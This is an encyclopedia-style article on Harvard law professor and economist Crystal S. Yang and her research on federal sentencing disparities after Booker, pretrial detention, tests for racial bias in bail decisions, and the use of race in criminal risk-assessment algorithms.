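# Crystal S. Yang: Harvard law professor and economist of bail, sentencing and risk-assessment algorithms

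## Training, posts and early research on sentencing

Crystal S. Yang is the Bennett Boskey Professor of Law at Harvard Law School and an economist who studies American criminal justice with court data. Much of her research concerns discretion. She examines how much a defendant's fate depends on which judge hears the case, and whether a statistical formula would decide better. Judges in the United States can keep a person in jail soon after an arrest, before any finding of guilt, and courts increasingly give them a computed risk score to help with that decision. Harvard Law School noted on Yang's promotion in 2019 that defense lawyers and plaintiffs in lawsuits against money bail had cited her work. The Supreme Court has also cited it.

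### Education and career

Yang's curriculum vitae lists four Harvard degrees: an A.B. in economics and an A.M. in statistics, both from 2008, and a law degree (J.D.) and a Ph.D. in economics, both from 2013. She arrived in 2004 intending to study chemistry, but a first-semester economics course changed her mind. In a Harvard Law School profile, she credits two mentors with shaping her path from there. The economist Claudia Goldin, whose interest in racial and gender inequality attracted her, encouraged her to pursue the doctorate. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics for whom she had worked as a research assistant, urged her to get the law degree as well and to consider being an economist at a law school.

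Yang was an Olin fellow at the University of Chicago's law school in 2013–14, where she taught a seminar in empirical criminal law. She joined the Harvard law faculty as an assistant professor in 2014 and almost immediately took leave to spend a year as a Special Assistant United States Attorney, a federal prosecutor, in Massachusetts, according to NBER's *Crystal Yang Named Codirector of Economics of Crime Working Group*. She investigated and prosecuted drug trafficking and argued several appeals before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

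She had studied sentencing until that year, when she sat through routine hearings and came to think that "things related to discretion and disparity were happening much earlier in the process", as she told Harvard Law School. She also came to think that economists had studied bail and detention too little. This led to her studies of bail with the economist Will Dobbie and, later, their work on algorithms.

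Harvard made her a full professor in 2019 and gave her the Boskey chair in 2022. Since 2021 she has co-directed the crime working group of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of academic economists. In 2023 she received the law school's teaching award and the Early Career Scholars Medal of the American Law Institute, which goes every two years to law professors whose work could improve the law. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies economic experts for litigation, lists her as an expert on algorithmic bias, labor markets, consumer bankruptcy and criminal justice.

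### Bail, detention and the judge-assignment design

An American criminal case begins with an arrest, and a judge or magistrate soon decides what happens to the defendant while the case is pending. Bail is the set of conditions, often a money deposit, on which the defendant goes free before trial. Pretrial detention means holding the defendant in jail until the case ends, because the judge refused release or the defendant could not raise the money. Meanwhile, the prosecutor chooses the charges and bargains with the defense. Most defendants plead guilty; in the federal data that Yang used, about 4 percent of cases went to trial. After a conviction, the judge passes sentence, and either side may be able to appeal.

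A bail decision depends largely on the judge's prediction of whether the defendant will commit pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested while on release. A risk-assessment algorithm is a statistical formula that scores how likely this is. Its designers use the records of past defendants to estimate how misconduct varied with factors such as age, charge and criminal record, and the formula uses those estimates to score each new defendant. The judge sees the score, often with a recommendation, and may depart from it.

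Judges tend to detain defendants with graver charges and longer records, whom courts would convict more often anyway, so simply comparing people in jail with people on release does not show what detention does to them. The judge-assignment design avoids this problem by studying courts that assign cases more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges in these courts receive, on average, the same sort of defendants, so any later difference between the two groups must come from what the judges did.

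Some invented numbers make the logic plain. Suppose that a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge 40. Of the strict judge's 100 defendants, 63 end up with a conviction; of the lenient judge's, 60. The groups were alike to begin with, so the 10 extra detentions must account for the 3 extra convictions:

effect of detention = (63 − 60) / (50 − 40) = 3 / 10 = 30 percentage points

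This figure applies to marginal defendants, whom a somewhat stricter judge would detain and a somewhat more lenient one would release. It does not apply to the 40 people both judges would detain or the 50 both would release.

The calculation needs several assumptions. Assignment must be close to random. If the strict judge sat mainly on weekend nights, when the police bring in different people, the groups would differ from the start. The judge must also affect convictions only through detention. If a strict judge imposed burdensome conditions on released defendants, and so pushed some of them into guilty pleas, the formula would wrongly include those convictions in the effect of jail. Finally, the judges must rank defendants in roughly the same order, which economists call monotonicity. If the strict judge detained 15 people whom the lenient one would release, but released 5 whom the lenient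 one would detain, the difference in detentions would still be 10. But the 3 extra convictions would be the net result of detaining one group and releasing the other, and the quotient would not be the average effect on either.

Yang's sentencing studies rely on the same random assignment of cases to judges but skip the division. Because these studies are about the judges' own behavior, they only need to compare the sentences given by judges who draw from the same pool of cases.

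### *Booker* and the differences between judges

Until the 1980s, a federal judge could impose almost any sentence between the statutory minimum and maximum. In a 1974 exercise, judges in the same region read identical case files, and for one defendant, one judge would have imposed three years and another twenty. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. The guidelines form a grid with 43 levels of offense seriousness on one axis (trespass starts at level 4, kidnapping at 32) and six categories of criminal history on the other. Each of the 258 cells contains a narrow range of months. A judge who went outside the range had to justify the departure to an appeals court.

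In *United States v. Booker*, decided on January 12, 2005, the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but need not follow it. After two further decisions in late 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, appeals courts could no longer presume that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and trial judges could depart from the range because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

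Early evidence on whether sentences depended more on the assigned judge after *Booker* came largely from a study of ten judges in Boston. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, Yang (2014) carried out the first national analysis, linking almost 400,000 defendants to their sentencing judges. She compared judges within the same courthouse and found that the differences between them had doubled after *Booker*.

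The draft, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013), shows the size of the effect most clearly. It uses a larger sample of over 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than roughly five in six judges, if severity follows a bell curve) added 2.6 months to a prison sentence. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, it added 5.3 months. The average federal sentence was about 50 months, so the added time rose from around 5 percent of a typical sentence to around 10 percent.

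Part of the disparity seemed to originate with prosecutors, so Yang recommended stronger appellate review and an end to mandatory minimums rather than the return to strict limits on judges' discretion that several officials had called for. Congress has attached mandatory minimum sentences to certain drug and firearms offenses, and *Booker* left these intact. If prosecutors chose such charges before anyone knew who the judge would be, the minimums should make judges' sentences more alike. In the draft, however, measured disparity fell by almost half when Yang removed the cases with mandatory minimums. Her explanation is that prosecutors adjust to the judge, perhaps by filing a superseding indictment, which replaces the original charges, after the case has been assigned. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because she did not observe the prosecutors' reasons.

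Judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, and so had never sentenced under binding guidelines, also departed from the recommended range more often than their longer-serving colleagues. This finding is relevant to *Molina-Martinez v. United States*, the case in which the Supreme Court cited the article. Saul Molina-Martinez had received 77 months, the bottom of a range of 77 to 96 months, but the probation office had miscounted his criminal history and the correct range was 70 to 87. Justice Kennedy (2016) held for the Court that such an error will usually be enough to show a reasonable probability of a different sentence, because the guidelines anchor judges' decisions. The vote was 8–0. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but objected to the prediction, since veterans of the mandatory system would give way to "new judges less wedded to the Guidelines". Yang's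 curriculum vitae lists the case among her judicial citations, and the citation almost certainly supports Alito's objection, because the majority's argument makes no use of her work.

### Race and sentencing after *Booker*

Wider differences between judges need not harm one racial group more than another. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, took up that question with records of about 900,000 federal defendants sentenced between fiscal years 1994 and 2010. In simplified form, her main equation for the Black–white gap is:

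sentence = β₀ + β₁(*Booker* × Black) + β₂*Booker* + β₃Black + controls + error

Here "*Booker*" equals one for sentences after the decision, and "Black" equals one for Black defendants, with white defendants as the comparison group. The coefficient β₃ is the gap between the two groups before the decision, and β₁ is the change in that gap afterward. The controls include the defendant's cell in the guidelines grid, the type of offense, any mandatory minimum, education, age, sex, the court and the date. She also allowed each racial group to have its own trend over time.

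The gap between Black and white defendants' sentences was about 2.5 months before *Booker* and widened by 1.9 months afterward, an increase of more than 75 percent. Black defendants became relatively more likely to be sentenced above the guideline range and somewhat less likely to be sentenced below it. Within the range, their sentences grew by 0.8 months relative to those of white defendants. Yang also split the years after *Booker* into two periods and found a widening of 1.6 months for the period before *Gall* and 3.2 months for the period after it.

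With almost no controls, the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants in the same data is about 28 months, but nearly all of it disappears after controlling for the offense and criminal record. The offense level partly reflects bargaining between lawyers and findings by the judge, however, so controlling for it would hide bias at those stages. Starr and Rehavi (2013) had made this criticism of the existing literature in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*. They followed cases from arrest onward, looked for a break in the trend around the Booker decision itself, and found "no evidence that racial disparity has increased since Booker".

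To address the complaint about controls, Yang replaced the final offense level with the offense recorded at arrest, in 399 categories. With this control, the gap widened by 2.6 months, although she could trace fewer than half of the defendants back to their arrest. She also tested eight false dates before *Booker* and found no significant widening at any of them. But when she let the effects of education, sex, citizenship and offense type change after *Booker* too, the estimate fell to 1.3 months and narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

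The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. A test for a sudden break in January 2005 will miss a change that builds up over years, and in Yang's own figures most of the change came after 2007. But an average over more than five years could more easily reflect other causes. The evidence that the gap grew in the later years therefore seems stronger than the evidence that *Booker* alone made it grow.

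To find out who was responsible, Yang needed the judges' names, which the sentencing commission removes from its files. She recovered them for about 60 percent of cases by matching the commission's records to a second database on details such as the court, the month, the fine and the length of the sentence. Matching on sentence length is a slight weakness, since an unusual sentence is presumably easier to match than a common one. She then tested whether each courthouse assigned defendants to judges at random and kept the 67 courts that passed. In these courts, the gap between the sentences of Black defendants and similar white defendants was 5.5 months larger under judges appointed after *Booker* than under their colleagues. The gap barely changed among judges appointed before *Booker*.

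Yang interpreted this as acculturation, in which judges kept the habits they had formed during years under binding guidelines. Politics could also explain it, because George W. Bush had appointed the new judges in her data. When she controlled for the behavior of all Bush appointees, the estimate fell to 4.4 months and was less statistically significant (p = 0.09), and she conceded that Bush might have chosen more conservative judges in his later years. Party does appear to matter in its own right. In *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, Cohen and Yang (2018) used over 500,000 cases and random assignment to compare judges by appointing president. The gap between sentences for Black and similar non-Black defendants was 3.0 months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees. Prosecutors also contributed to racial disparities, because Black defendants became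 more likely after *Booker* to face a mandatory minimum that constrained the sentence.

### Other research

Yang has also written on consumer bankruptcy, immigration enforcement and the job prospects of people with criminal records. Her recent work with the economist Marcella Alsan is about conditions in jails. In *"Something Works" in U.S. Jails* (2025), Yang, Alsan, Arkey Barnett and Peter Hull studied IGNITE, an education program for people in jail, and found that it reduced misconduct in custody and later reoffending. Alsan and Yang have also run a randomized trial to measure how accrediting a jail's health care affects the care and health of the people held there. In accreditation, an outside body checks the jail's medical services against a set of standards.

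## Bail and pretrial detention: the studies with Will Dobbie

Will Dobbie, now at the Harvard Kennedy School, taught at Princeton when he and Yang began studying bail together. They have measured how detention affects defendants and tested whether bail judges treat Black and white defendants alike.

In many places, a bail hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes, and the defendant appears by video from jail (Dobbie and Yang 2021, *The US Pretrial System*). Whether the defendant is released usually depends on money. Among felony defendants in the 75 largest counties in 2009, 34 percent stayed in jail because they had not paid bail, while judges refused bail to only 4 percent.

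### What detention does to defendants

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Dobbie, Goldin and Yang studied more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. Both places assign bail judges more or less at random, so they could use the judge-assignment design. They compared defendants released within three days with those detained longer. They also matched over 300,000 of them to federal tax records, which show wages, unemployment insurance and the Earned Income Tax Credit (a subsidy for low-paid workers).

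Detention raised the probability of a guilty verdict or plea by 14 percentage points, or about a quarter relative to the rate for released defendants. Most of the increase came from guilty pleas. A prosecutor may offer a defendant jailed on a minor charge a sentence of "time served" in exchange for a plea, which lets the defendant go home that day. Consistent with this explanation, detention had no significant effect on whether defendants served further time after the case. Studies of New York City, Pittsburgh and the federal courts have also found that detention or money bail hurts defendants' cases.

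The estimated effect on work is large but uncertain. Detention lowered the probability of having a formal job three to four years after the hearing by an estimated 9.4 percentage points. Harvard Law School reported this as "9.4% less likely", which understates the estimate. About 38 percent of detained defendants had formal earnings in those years, so a fall of 9.4 points is a drop of about a quarter. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) called the evidence on employment "suggestive" in the working paper of the same title, and that description also fits the published estimate.

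In their review, Dobbie and Yang estimate that detention lowered the probability of rearrest before the end of the case by 18.9 percentage points, because people in jail cannot commit crimes outside it. After the case ended, detention raised the probability of rearrest by 12.1 points, perhaps because people who had lost their jobs turned to crime. These opposite effects explain an apparent contradiction between the article's abstract, which reports "no net effect on future crime", and Yang's statement to Harvard Law School that "You're more likely to commit future crimes as a result of being detained."

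So if judges detained 100 more marginal defendants, the police would rearrest about 19 fewer of them while their cases were open and about 12 more of them later. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the same person can appear in both counts and each estimate has a wide margin of error. The effect over the two periods together was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yang's remark is therefore misleading about the total effect, though it is true of the period after the case. Detention clearly improved court attendance, reducing missed court dates by 15.6 percentage points.

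### The price of detention and the case for reform

In their 2018 study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang estimated that detaining one marginal defendant has a net cost to society of between $55,143 and $99,124. The estimate includes the cost of jail, of finding people who miss court, and of crime before and after the trial, as well as defendants' lost income. It leaves out the value of lost freedom and of any crime that the prospect of jail deters among people not yet arrested.

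Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, calculated the loss to the defendant alone. They started from the yearly losses in the tax data:

$948 in earnings + $293 in unemployment insurance + $209 in tax credits = $1,450 a year

They then assumed that the proportional loss would last for the rest of a working life and discounted it at 3 percent a year back to age 34, the average age in the sample. The result is about $29,000.

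The $29,000 estimate has been cited more widely than the evidence behind it justifies. Nearly two-thirds of it is based on the $948 estimate for lost earnings, which has a standard error of $1,128. The estimated loss of unemployment insurance is larger than the $245 that the average detained defendant received. This is possible because marginal defendants may differ from the average, but it could also be the result of a noisy estimate. Dobbie and Yang describe $29,000 as the loss from "just three days" in jail, but three days was the cutoff for counting someone as detained, and the detained group includes people who spent much longer in jail.

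Dobbie and Yang estimated that ending money bail could raise incomes nationwide by up to $80.91 billion a year. They took 10.08 million annual arrests, assumed the detention rate would fall from 37.71 to 10 percent, and multiplied the resulting 2.79 million releases by $29,000. They rightly call this an upper bound, since the calculation applies the detention rate for felonies to every arrest and counts people arrested twice as two people. It also applies the $29,000 estimate to everyone, though that figure is for marginal defendants, who make up only about 13 percent of the sample and mostly face lesser charges.

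Dobbie and Yang also looked for wider harm from detention. Across 24 counties, a rise of 10 percentage points in the detention rate between 2000 and 2009 was associated with a rise of 1.41 percentage points in the poverty rate among people aged 25 to 44. They stress that this is weak evidence of causation, because there were few counties and no random assignment.

Yang had argued in *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (2017) for weighing the harms of detention against its benefits, and she and Dobbie wrote *Proposals for Improving the U.S. Pretrial System* (2019) for the Hamilton Project, a policy program at Brookings. In the 2021 papers they favor ending money bail and letting the police issue citations instead of making arrests. They also point to text-message reminders, which greatly reduce missed court dates at little cost. They think laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records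 may come too late, because the damage begins in the first days after an arrest.

Later evidence from Kentucky broadly supports Yang and Dobbie's findings for minor cases. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. The program cut hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. These studies don't establish what would happen if courts released people accused of serious violence.

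### A test for racial bias

Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia were 2.4 percentage points more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial. Bias could explain this, but so could real differences in the risk of pretrial misconduct. To separate the two, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which is based on how borderline decisions turn out, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018).

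Suppose that a judge releases everyone whose risk of misconduct is at most 20 percent, whatever their race. About 20 percent of the marginal white defendants, who sit right at that limit, will go on to commit misconduct, and so will about 20 percent of the marginal Black defendants. This is true even if one group is riskier on average, because the judge will simply detain more of that group. Now suppose that the judge accepts a risk of 30 percent from white defendants and only 10 percent from Black defendants. The misconduct rates at the margin will then be 30 and 10 percent, and the gap between them measures the bias:

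bias against Black defendants = misconduct rate of marginal white defendants − misconduct rate of marginal Black defendants

A judge with no ill will can produce the same gap. If the judge applies a 30 percent limit to everyone but overestimates the risk of Black defendants by 20 points, the marginal Black defendant will again have a true risk of 10 percent. The test can therefore detect bias but cannot distinguish hostility from error.

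Average misconduct rates among all released defendants are not a reliable test for bias. If most white defendants had a 5 percent risk of misconduct and most Black defendants had a 15 percent risk, a judge who applied the same 20 percent limit to everyone would still see more misconduct among the Black defendants released. In the actual data, the averages were close and suggested, if anything, a slight bias against white defendants.

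Arnold and colleagues used 256,253 cases to estimate the rearrest rates of marginal defendants, applying the judge-assignment design to each race separately. They divided the extra rearrests under lenient judges by the extra releases. This ratio approximates the rearrest rate of marginal defendants because people in jail can rarely be rearrested. It was 23.6 percent for white defendants and 1.4 percent for Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gives every judge equal weight, produced a gap of 23.1 points.

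The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 2 to 42 points. Most of the evidence also comes from Miami. For Philadelphia, where the data cover only seven judges, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) report a gap of 4.5 points with a standard error of 18.3 in their *Online Appendix*. That estimate is compatible with either no bias or a large bias.

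The 1.4 percent figure is strange because the rearrest rate among all released Black defendants was close to 19 percent, and a judge who ranked people correctly would have the riskiest releases at the margin. Arnold and colleagues conclude that judges badly misjudge Black defendants. On their reading, even strict judges release some high-risk people, while judges disagree about people who are fairly safe.

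### Why stereotypes?

Such errors suggested to the authors that the bias came from inaccurate stereotypes more than from hostility. They drew on a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which people exaggerate whatever most distinguishes one group from another. Black defendants in the data were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5 percent. A judge who thinks in stereotypes would treat this modest difference as typical of the whole group. In the model, the believed share of Black defendants at risk level *t* is proportional to:

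(true Black share at *t*) × (true Black share at *t* / true white share at *t*)^θ

When θ is zero, beliefs are accurate, and larger values mean greater exaggeration. If judges had applied their limit for white defendants to everyone, they would have released 70.8 percent of Black defendants instead of 68.8 percent. A θ of 1.9 accounts for the difference by raising the average risk that judges perceive in Black defendants from 23.5 to 28.8 percent. But the authors chose θ to match the actual release rate, so this shows only that stereotypes could explain the gap.

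Their other evidence is more independent. Black judges showed about as much bias against Black defendants as white judges did, which is hard to reconcile with most theories of racial hostility. Yang and her coauthors found no bias against Hispanic defendants, whose risks resembled those of other white defendants. Among Miami's judges, who handle bail only on occasional weekends, the gap was 48.7 points for the less experienced half and statistically insignificant for the rest. Experience should correct a mistaken belief, but there is no obvious reason it would remove dislike. But the difference between the two halves was not significant (p = 0.19), and the comparison of Black and white judges was imprecise. The researchers call their evidence for stereotypes "suggestive", which seems right. They recommended more training and feedback for judges, and thought that risk-assessment algorithms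 might also help.

### The dispute over the definition of bias

The economists Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy challenged the logic of the test in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, a 2020 working paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2024. They argue that an unbiased judge need not produce equal misconduct rates at the margin, because the judge may care about things other than misconduct.

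A judge who wants to spare people from losing their jobs might accept a misconduct risk of up to 30 percent from defendants who have work and 10 percent from those who don't, and ignore race entirely. If the marginal white defendants all had jobs and the marginal Black defendants had none, their misconduct rates would be 30 and 10 percent. The test would show a bias of 20 percentage points, even though the judge would treat defendants in the same circumstances alike.

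The 2018 article was open to this objection because it formally defined a biased judge as one who sees a greater benefit in releasing a white defendant than an "observably identical" Black defendant. In their correction, Arnold and colleagues concede that this definition was "insufficiently precise" and credit the critique with showing them this. Under the amended definition, a judge is biased if the limit is higher for white than for Black defendants at the margin, whether or not the two are otherwise similar. They present this as their original meaning. The three also wrote a separate comment on the critique, which Yang lists among her unpublished manuscripts.

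The correction keeps the test valid by broadening the definition of bias. The judge who protects jobs now counts as biased, because the effect is to hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for reasons unrelated to their risk. That usage is defensible, and the original article did say that its definition included bias working through factors such as the type of charge. Still, many readers will have taken "racial bias" to mean that judges respond to race itself.

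Arnold and colleagues have some evidence for the narrower claim. When they reweighted the cases so that Black and white defendants matched on recorded characteristics, the gap was 23.8 points, about the same as before. They also noted that marginal white defendants were no more likely than marginal Black defendants to have formal jobs in the years after the hearing, which counts against the example of the judge who protects jobs. But reweighting cannot account for anything the judge saw and the court did not record, so the objection still holds for those factors.

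### What the outcome test misses

A judge can also pass the test and still treat the races unequally. Suppose Black defendants in some city have a higher average risk of misconduct, and a judge who knows little about each person uses race to help estimate that risk. If the judge's estimates are accurate, misconduct rates at the margin will be equal across races. But among defendants who would have caused no trouble if released, Black defendants will be more likely to go to jail than white defendants. Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination.

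*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) builds directly on the earlier test, though Yang was not an author. It compares release rates for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This measure comes from the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory even if no one intends to discriminate.

Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released. If cases were randomly assigned to a judge who released everyone, the outcomes would show the average risk of each group. No such judge exists, so the authors estimated those averages by extending the trend among the most lenient judges to a release rate of 100 percent. They could then remove the part of the gap in release rates that reflects a real difference in risk.

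In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. At least 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 percent, remained between defendants with equal potential for misconduct. Both racial bias and accurate statistical discrimination contributed. The estimate depends on extrapolation and on the premise that misconduct is the only legitimate ground for detention, but it does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order. Discrimination in New York was greater among judges who were not newly appointed, which does not fit well with the stereotype explanation. In Miami, inexperienced judges had appeared to discriminate more. The two studies measure different things in different courts, but the pattern does not support the hope that experience eliminates discrimination.

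### Changing judges' beliefs

If mistaken beliefs cause the disparity, correcting them should reduce it. Yang told Harvard Law School that she was developing field experiments with judges to see what would narrow racial gaps, and in January 2026 Dobbie presented results from one such experiment at Brown University. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities*, the work took five years and involved two court systems. The researchers first surveyed judges about their own release rates and about misconduct among white and nonwhite defendants. They then gave the judges training and accurate data on racial disparities in the court and on their own decisions, and surveyed them again.

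Many judges had been wrong about their own release rates and the racial gaps in them. The information largely corrected these errors, but the judges kept making decisions as before and the racial gap in release rates persisted.

This counts against the simplest version of the stereotype explanation, in which judges detain too many Black defendants because of a factual mistake and would stop once they learned the truth. How strongly it does so depends on which beliefs changed. The stereotype in the 2018 article concerns risk, and a judge can learn that he releases fewer Black defendants while still believing that they are more dangerous, and may even think the gap is justified. If the judges also came to hold accurate beliefs about misconduct and still did not change their decisions, something else must be the cause, perhaps snap judgments that a survey doesn't measure or aims other than preventing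 misconduct.

Training and feedback, which Arnold, Dobbie and Yang had recommended in 2018, left the disparity in place here. Public pressure might be more effective. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* describes a trial that Dobbie and colleagues planned for about 50 felony bail judges in four Texas counties. Judges would receive private feedback, and a website would publish each judge's detention figures and racial gaps.

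## Race in predictive algorithms: the 2020 equal protection argument

In 2018, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that inaccurate stereotypes probably distorted bail decisions, and they thought risk-assessment algorithms might help. But these algorithms are built from court records, and in many of those records Black defendants miss court or are rearrested more often than otherwise similar white defendants. Designers must decide whether a risk score may reflect that difference.

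In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) argued that leaving race out of an algorithm, the usual approach, does not make its scores race-neutral. They wanted designers to use race when building the formula but ignore it when scoring a defendant. They wrote that they were "not offering a wholehearted endorsement" of algorithms in all aspects of life, but were concerned with how to make an algorithm fair if a court is going to use one.

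### Why designers leave race out

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and many policies fail this test.

When Yang and Dobbie wrote, there was no precedent on how these rules apply to a risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, because it made the predictions more accurate, but the defendant had argued due process, not equal protection. Most legal scholars still assumed that including race would be unconstitutional, and Sonja Starr wrote in 2014 of a "general consensus" on the point. J. C. Oleson, among the few who disagreed, argued that preventing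 crime is a compelling interest and that race improves prediction, so a score could treat race as a "plus factor", as the Supreme Court then allowed in university admissions.

The Constitution restricts the use of race itself more than the use of inputs that correlate with it, such as education or zip code. A policy that does not mention race violates the Equal Protection Clause only if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. The main objection to these inputs is therefore that they are unfair.

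Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight predictive tools widely used in areas from policing to parole. All eight exclude race and include some measure of past crime, but their designers disagreed about almost all the other inputs. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that at least 40 jurisdictions had adopted, leaves out education, employment and neighborhood, while COMPAS uses education and employment. Yang and Dobbie could find no principle behind these choices, since criminal history also correlates with race.

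Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending but dropped it because race was, in the commission's view, "standing in" for poverty, bad schools and other things the commission could not measure. Yang and Dobbie worried that once race is removed, other inputs will stand in for it.

### Direct and proxy effects

Race has a direct effect on a risk score when the algorithm uses race itself as an input, so that two defendants who differ only in race receive different scores. Leaving race out of the estimation removes this effect but creates a proxy effect, in which inputs correlated with race take on extra weight.

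With a criminal record as the only other input, the full model is:

risk = b0 + b2 × record + b3 × Black

Here b2 is the weight on having a record, and b3 is the direct effect of race. Let *a* be the difference in the share of Black defendants between people with a record and people without one. If the designer drops race and estimates the model again, the weight on a record becomes:

b2 + b3·a

The second term is the proxy effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if race does not predict the outcome (b3 = 0) or the input is unrelated to race (a = 0).

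Yang and Dobbie illustrate this by predicting whether 50 Black and 50 white defendants will miss court. Eighty percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have a record. When the model includes race, having a record adds 54.1 percentage points to a defendant's predicted risk, and being Black adds 33.0.

To find *a*, count the people with and without records. Black defendants make up 40 of the 55 people with a record (72.7 percent) and 10 of the 45 without one (22.2 percent), so *a* is about 0.505. Without race in the model, the weight on a record is therefore:

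54.1 + (33.0 × 0.505) ≈ 70.7 points

The additional 16.6 points count against everyone with a record, including white defendants, but more Black defendants have one.

### Two ways to remove the proxy effect

A designer who dropped every input that correlates with race would have almost nothing left to use. Yang and Dobbie quote a research director at Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything."

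Their two proposals keep the correlated inputs and change how the designer handles them. Both rely on the distinction between the estimation step, in which the designer calculates weights from past cases, and the prediction step, in which the formula applies those weights to a new defendant.

The "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm follows a method by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The designer includes race when estimating the weights, so a record receives its uninflated weight of 54.1 points. When making predictions, the designer replaces each defendant's race with the population average, which is 0.5 in the example. Everyone starts with the same 20.3 points, and anyone with a record gets 54.1 more.

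The "minorities-as-whites" algorithm estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. In the example, white defendants without a record never miss court, and two-thirds of those with a record do. The algorithm therefore predicts a zero risk of missing court for every defendant without a record and a risk of about 67 percent for every defendant with one.

The four models produce these average predicted risks:

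| Model | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race used | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Race excluded | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Colorblinding-inputs | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Minorities-as-whites | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Simply excluding race narrows the gap by 25 points. Colorblinding narrows it by another 8, and minorities-as-whites by only 2. Minorities-as-whites lowers Black defendants' average score more than colorblinding does, but it also lowers white defendants' average and underestimates how many people will miss court. In the example, half of all defendants would miss court, but the formula predicts about 37 percent.

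Lower scores also would not necessarily keep anyone out of jail. When a record is the only input, each of the last three models ranks everyone with a record above everyone without one. A court that jailed the 55 people with the highest scores would jail the same 40 Black and 15 white defendants under all three. The proposals can change who goes to jail if the court uses a fixed cutoff, or if the model has several inputs and the correction changes their relative weights.

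Yang and Dobbie knew of no jurisdiction that used either proposal, although one of their footnotes describes a tool close to the first. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had drafted the tool, but the state had not yet put it into effect. It left race out of the score but controlled for race when estimating the weights of the other factors.

### The test in New York City

Yang and Dobbie measured how much proxy effects matter in practice using records of arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. They kept the 379,048 cases that involved Black or white men and continued after arraignment. They then had to drop defendants who stayed in jail, because nobody knows whether those men would have come to court. This left 264,379 cases, 76 percent of them with Black defendants. The main outcome was missing court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider when setting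 bail.

Yang and Dobbie built a model similar to the Public Safety Assessment, using age, past convictions, missed court dates and the current charge. All the inputs correlated with race. With so many cases, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so the size of the proxy effects is more informative than their statistical significance.

The proxy effects were small. Being Black added 3.5 points to the predicted risk of missing court, and leaving race out shifted little of this onto the other inputs. The largest change was for a drunk-driving charge, which lowered predicted risk by 6.4 points with race in the model and by 7.2 points without it. White defendants were three times as likely to face this charge, so it partly served as a proxy for being white. Ten more years of age lowered predicted risk by 2.6 points with race in the model and by 2.8 points without it. Criminal history,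 which has a large proxy effect in the invented example, had almost none here. Each past missed court date added 2.4 points in both versions, and the weights on past convictions changed by 0.2 points or less.

The test also provides little evidence about the Public Safety Assessment itself. It doesn't treat drunk driving as a separate input, and it deliberately excludes neighborhood and socioeconomic status, whereas the New York model includes average income in the county of arrest. But the New York model has no data on education or employment, and proxy effects could be larger in tools that use them.

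Yang and Dobbie then simulated what would happen if the city released the half of defendants with the lowest scores:

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race used | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race excluded | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding-inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 70.3% | 8.42% |

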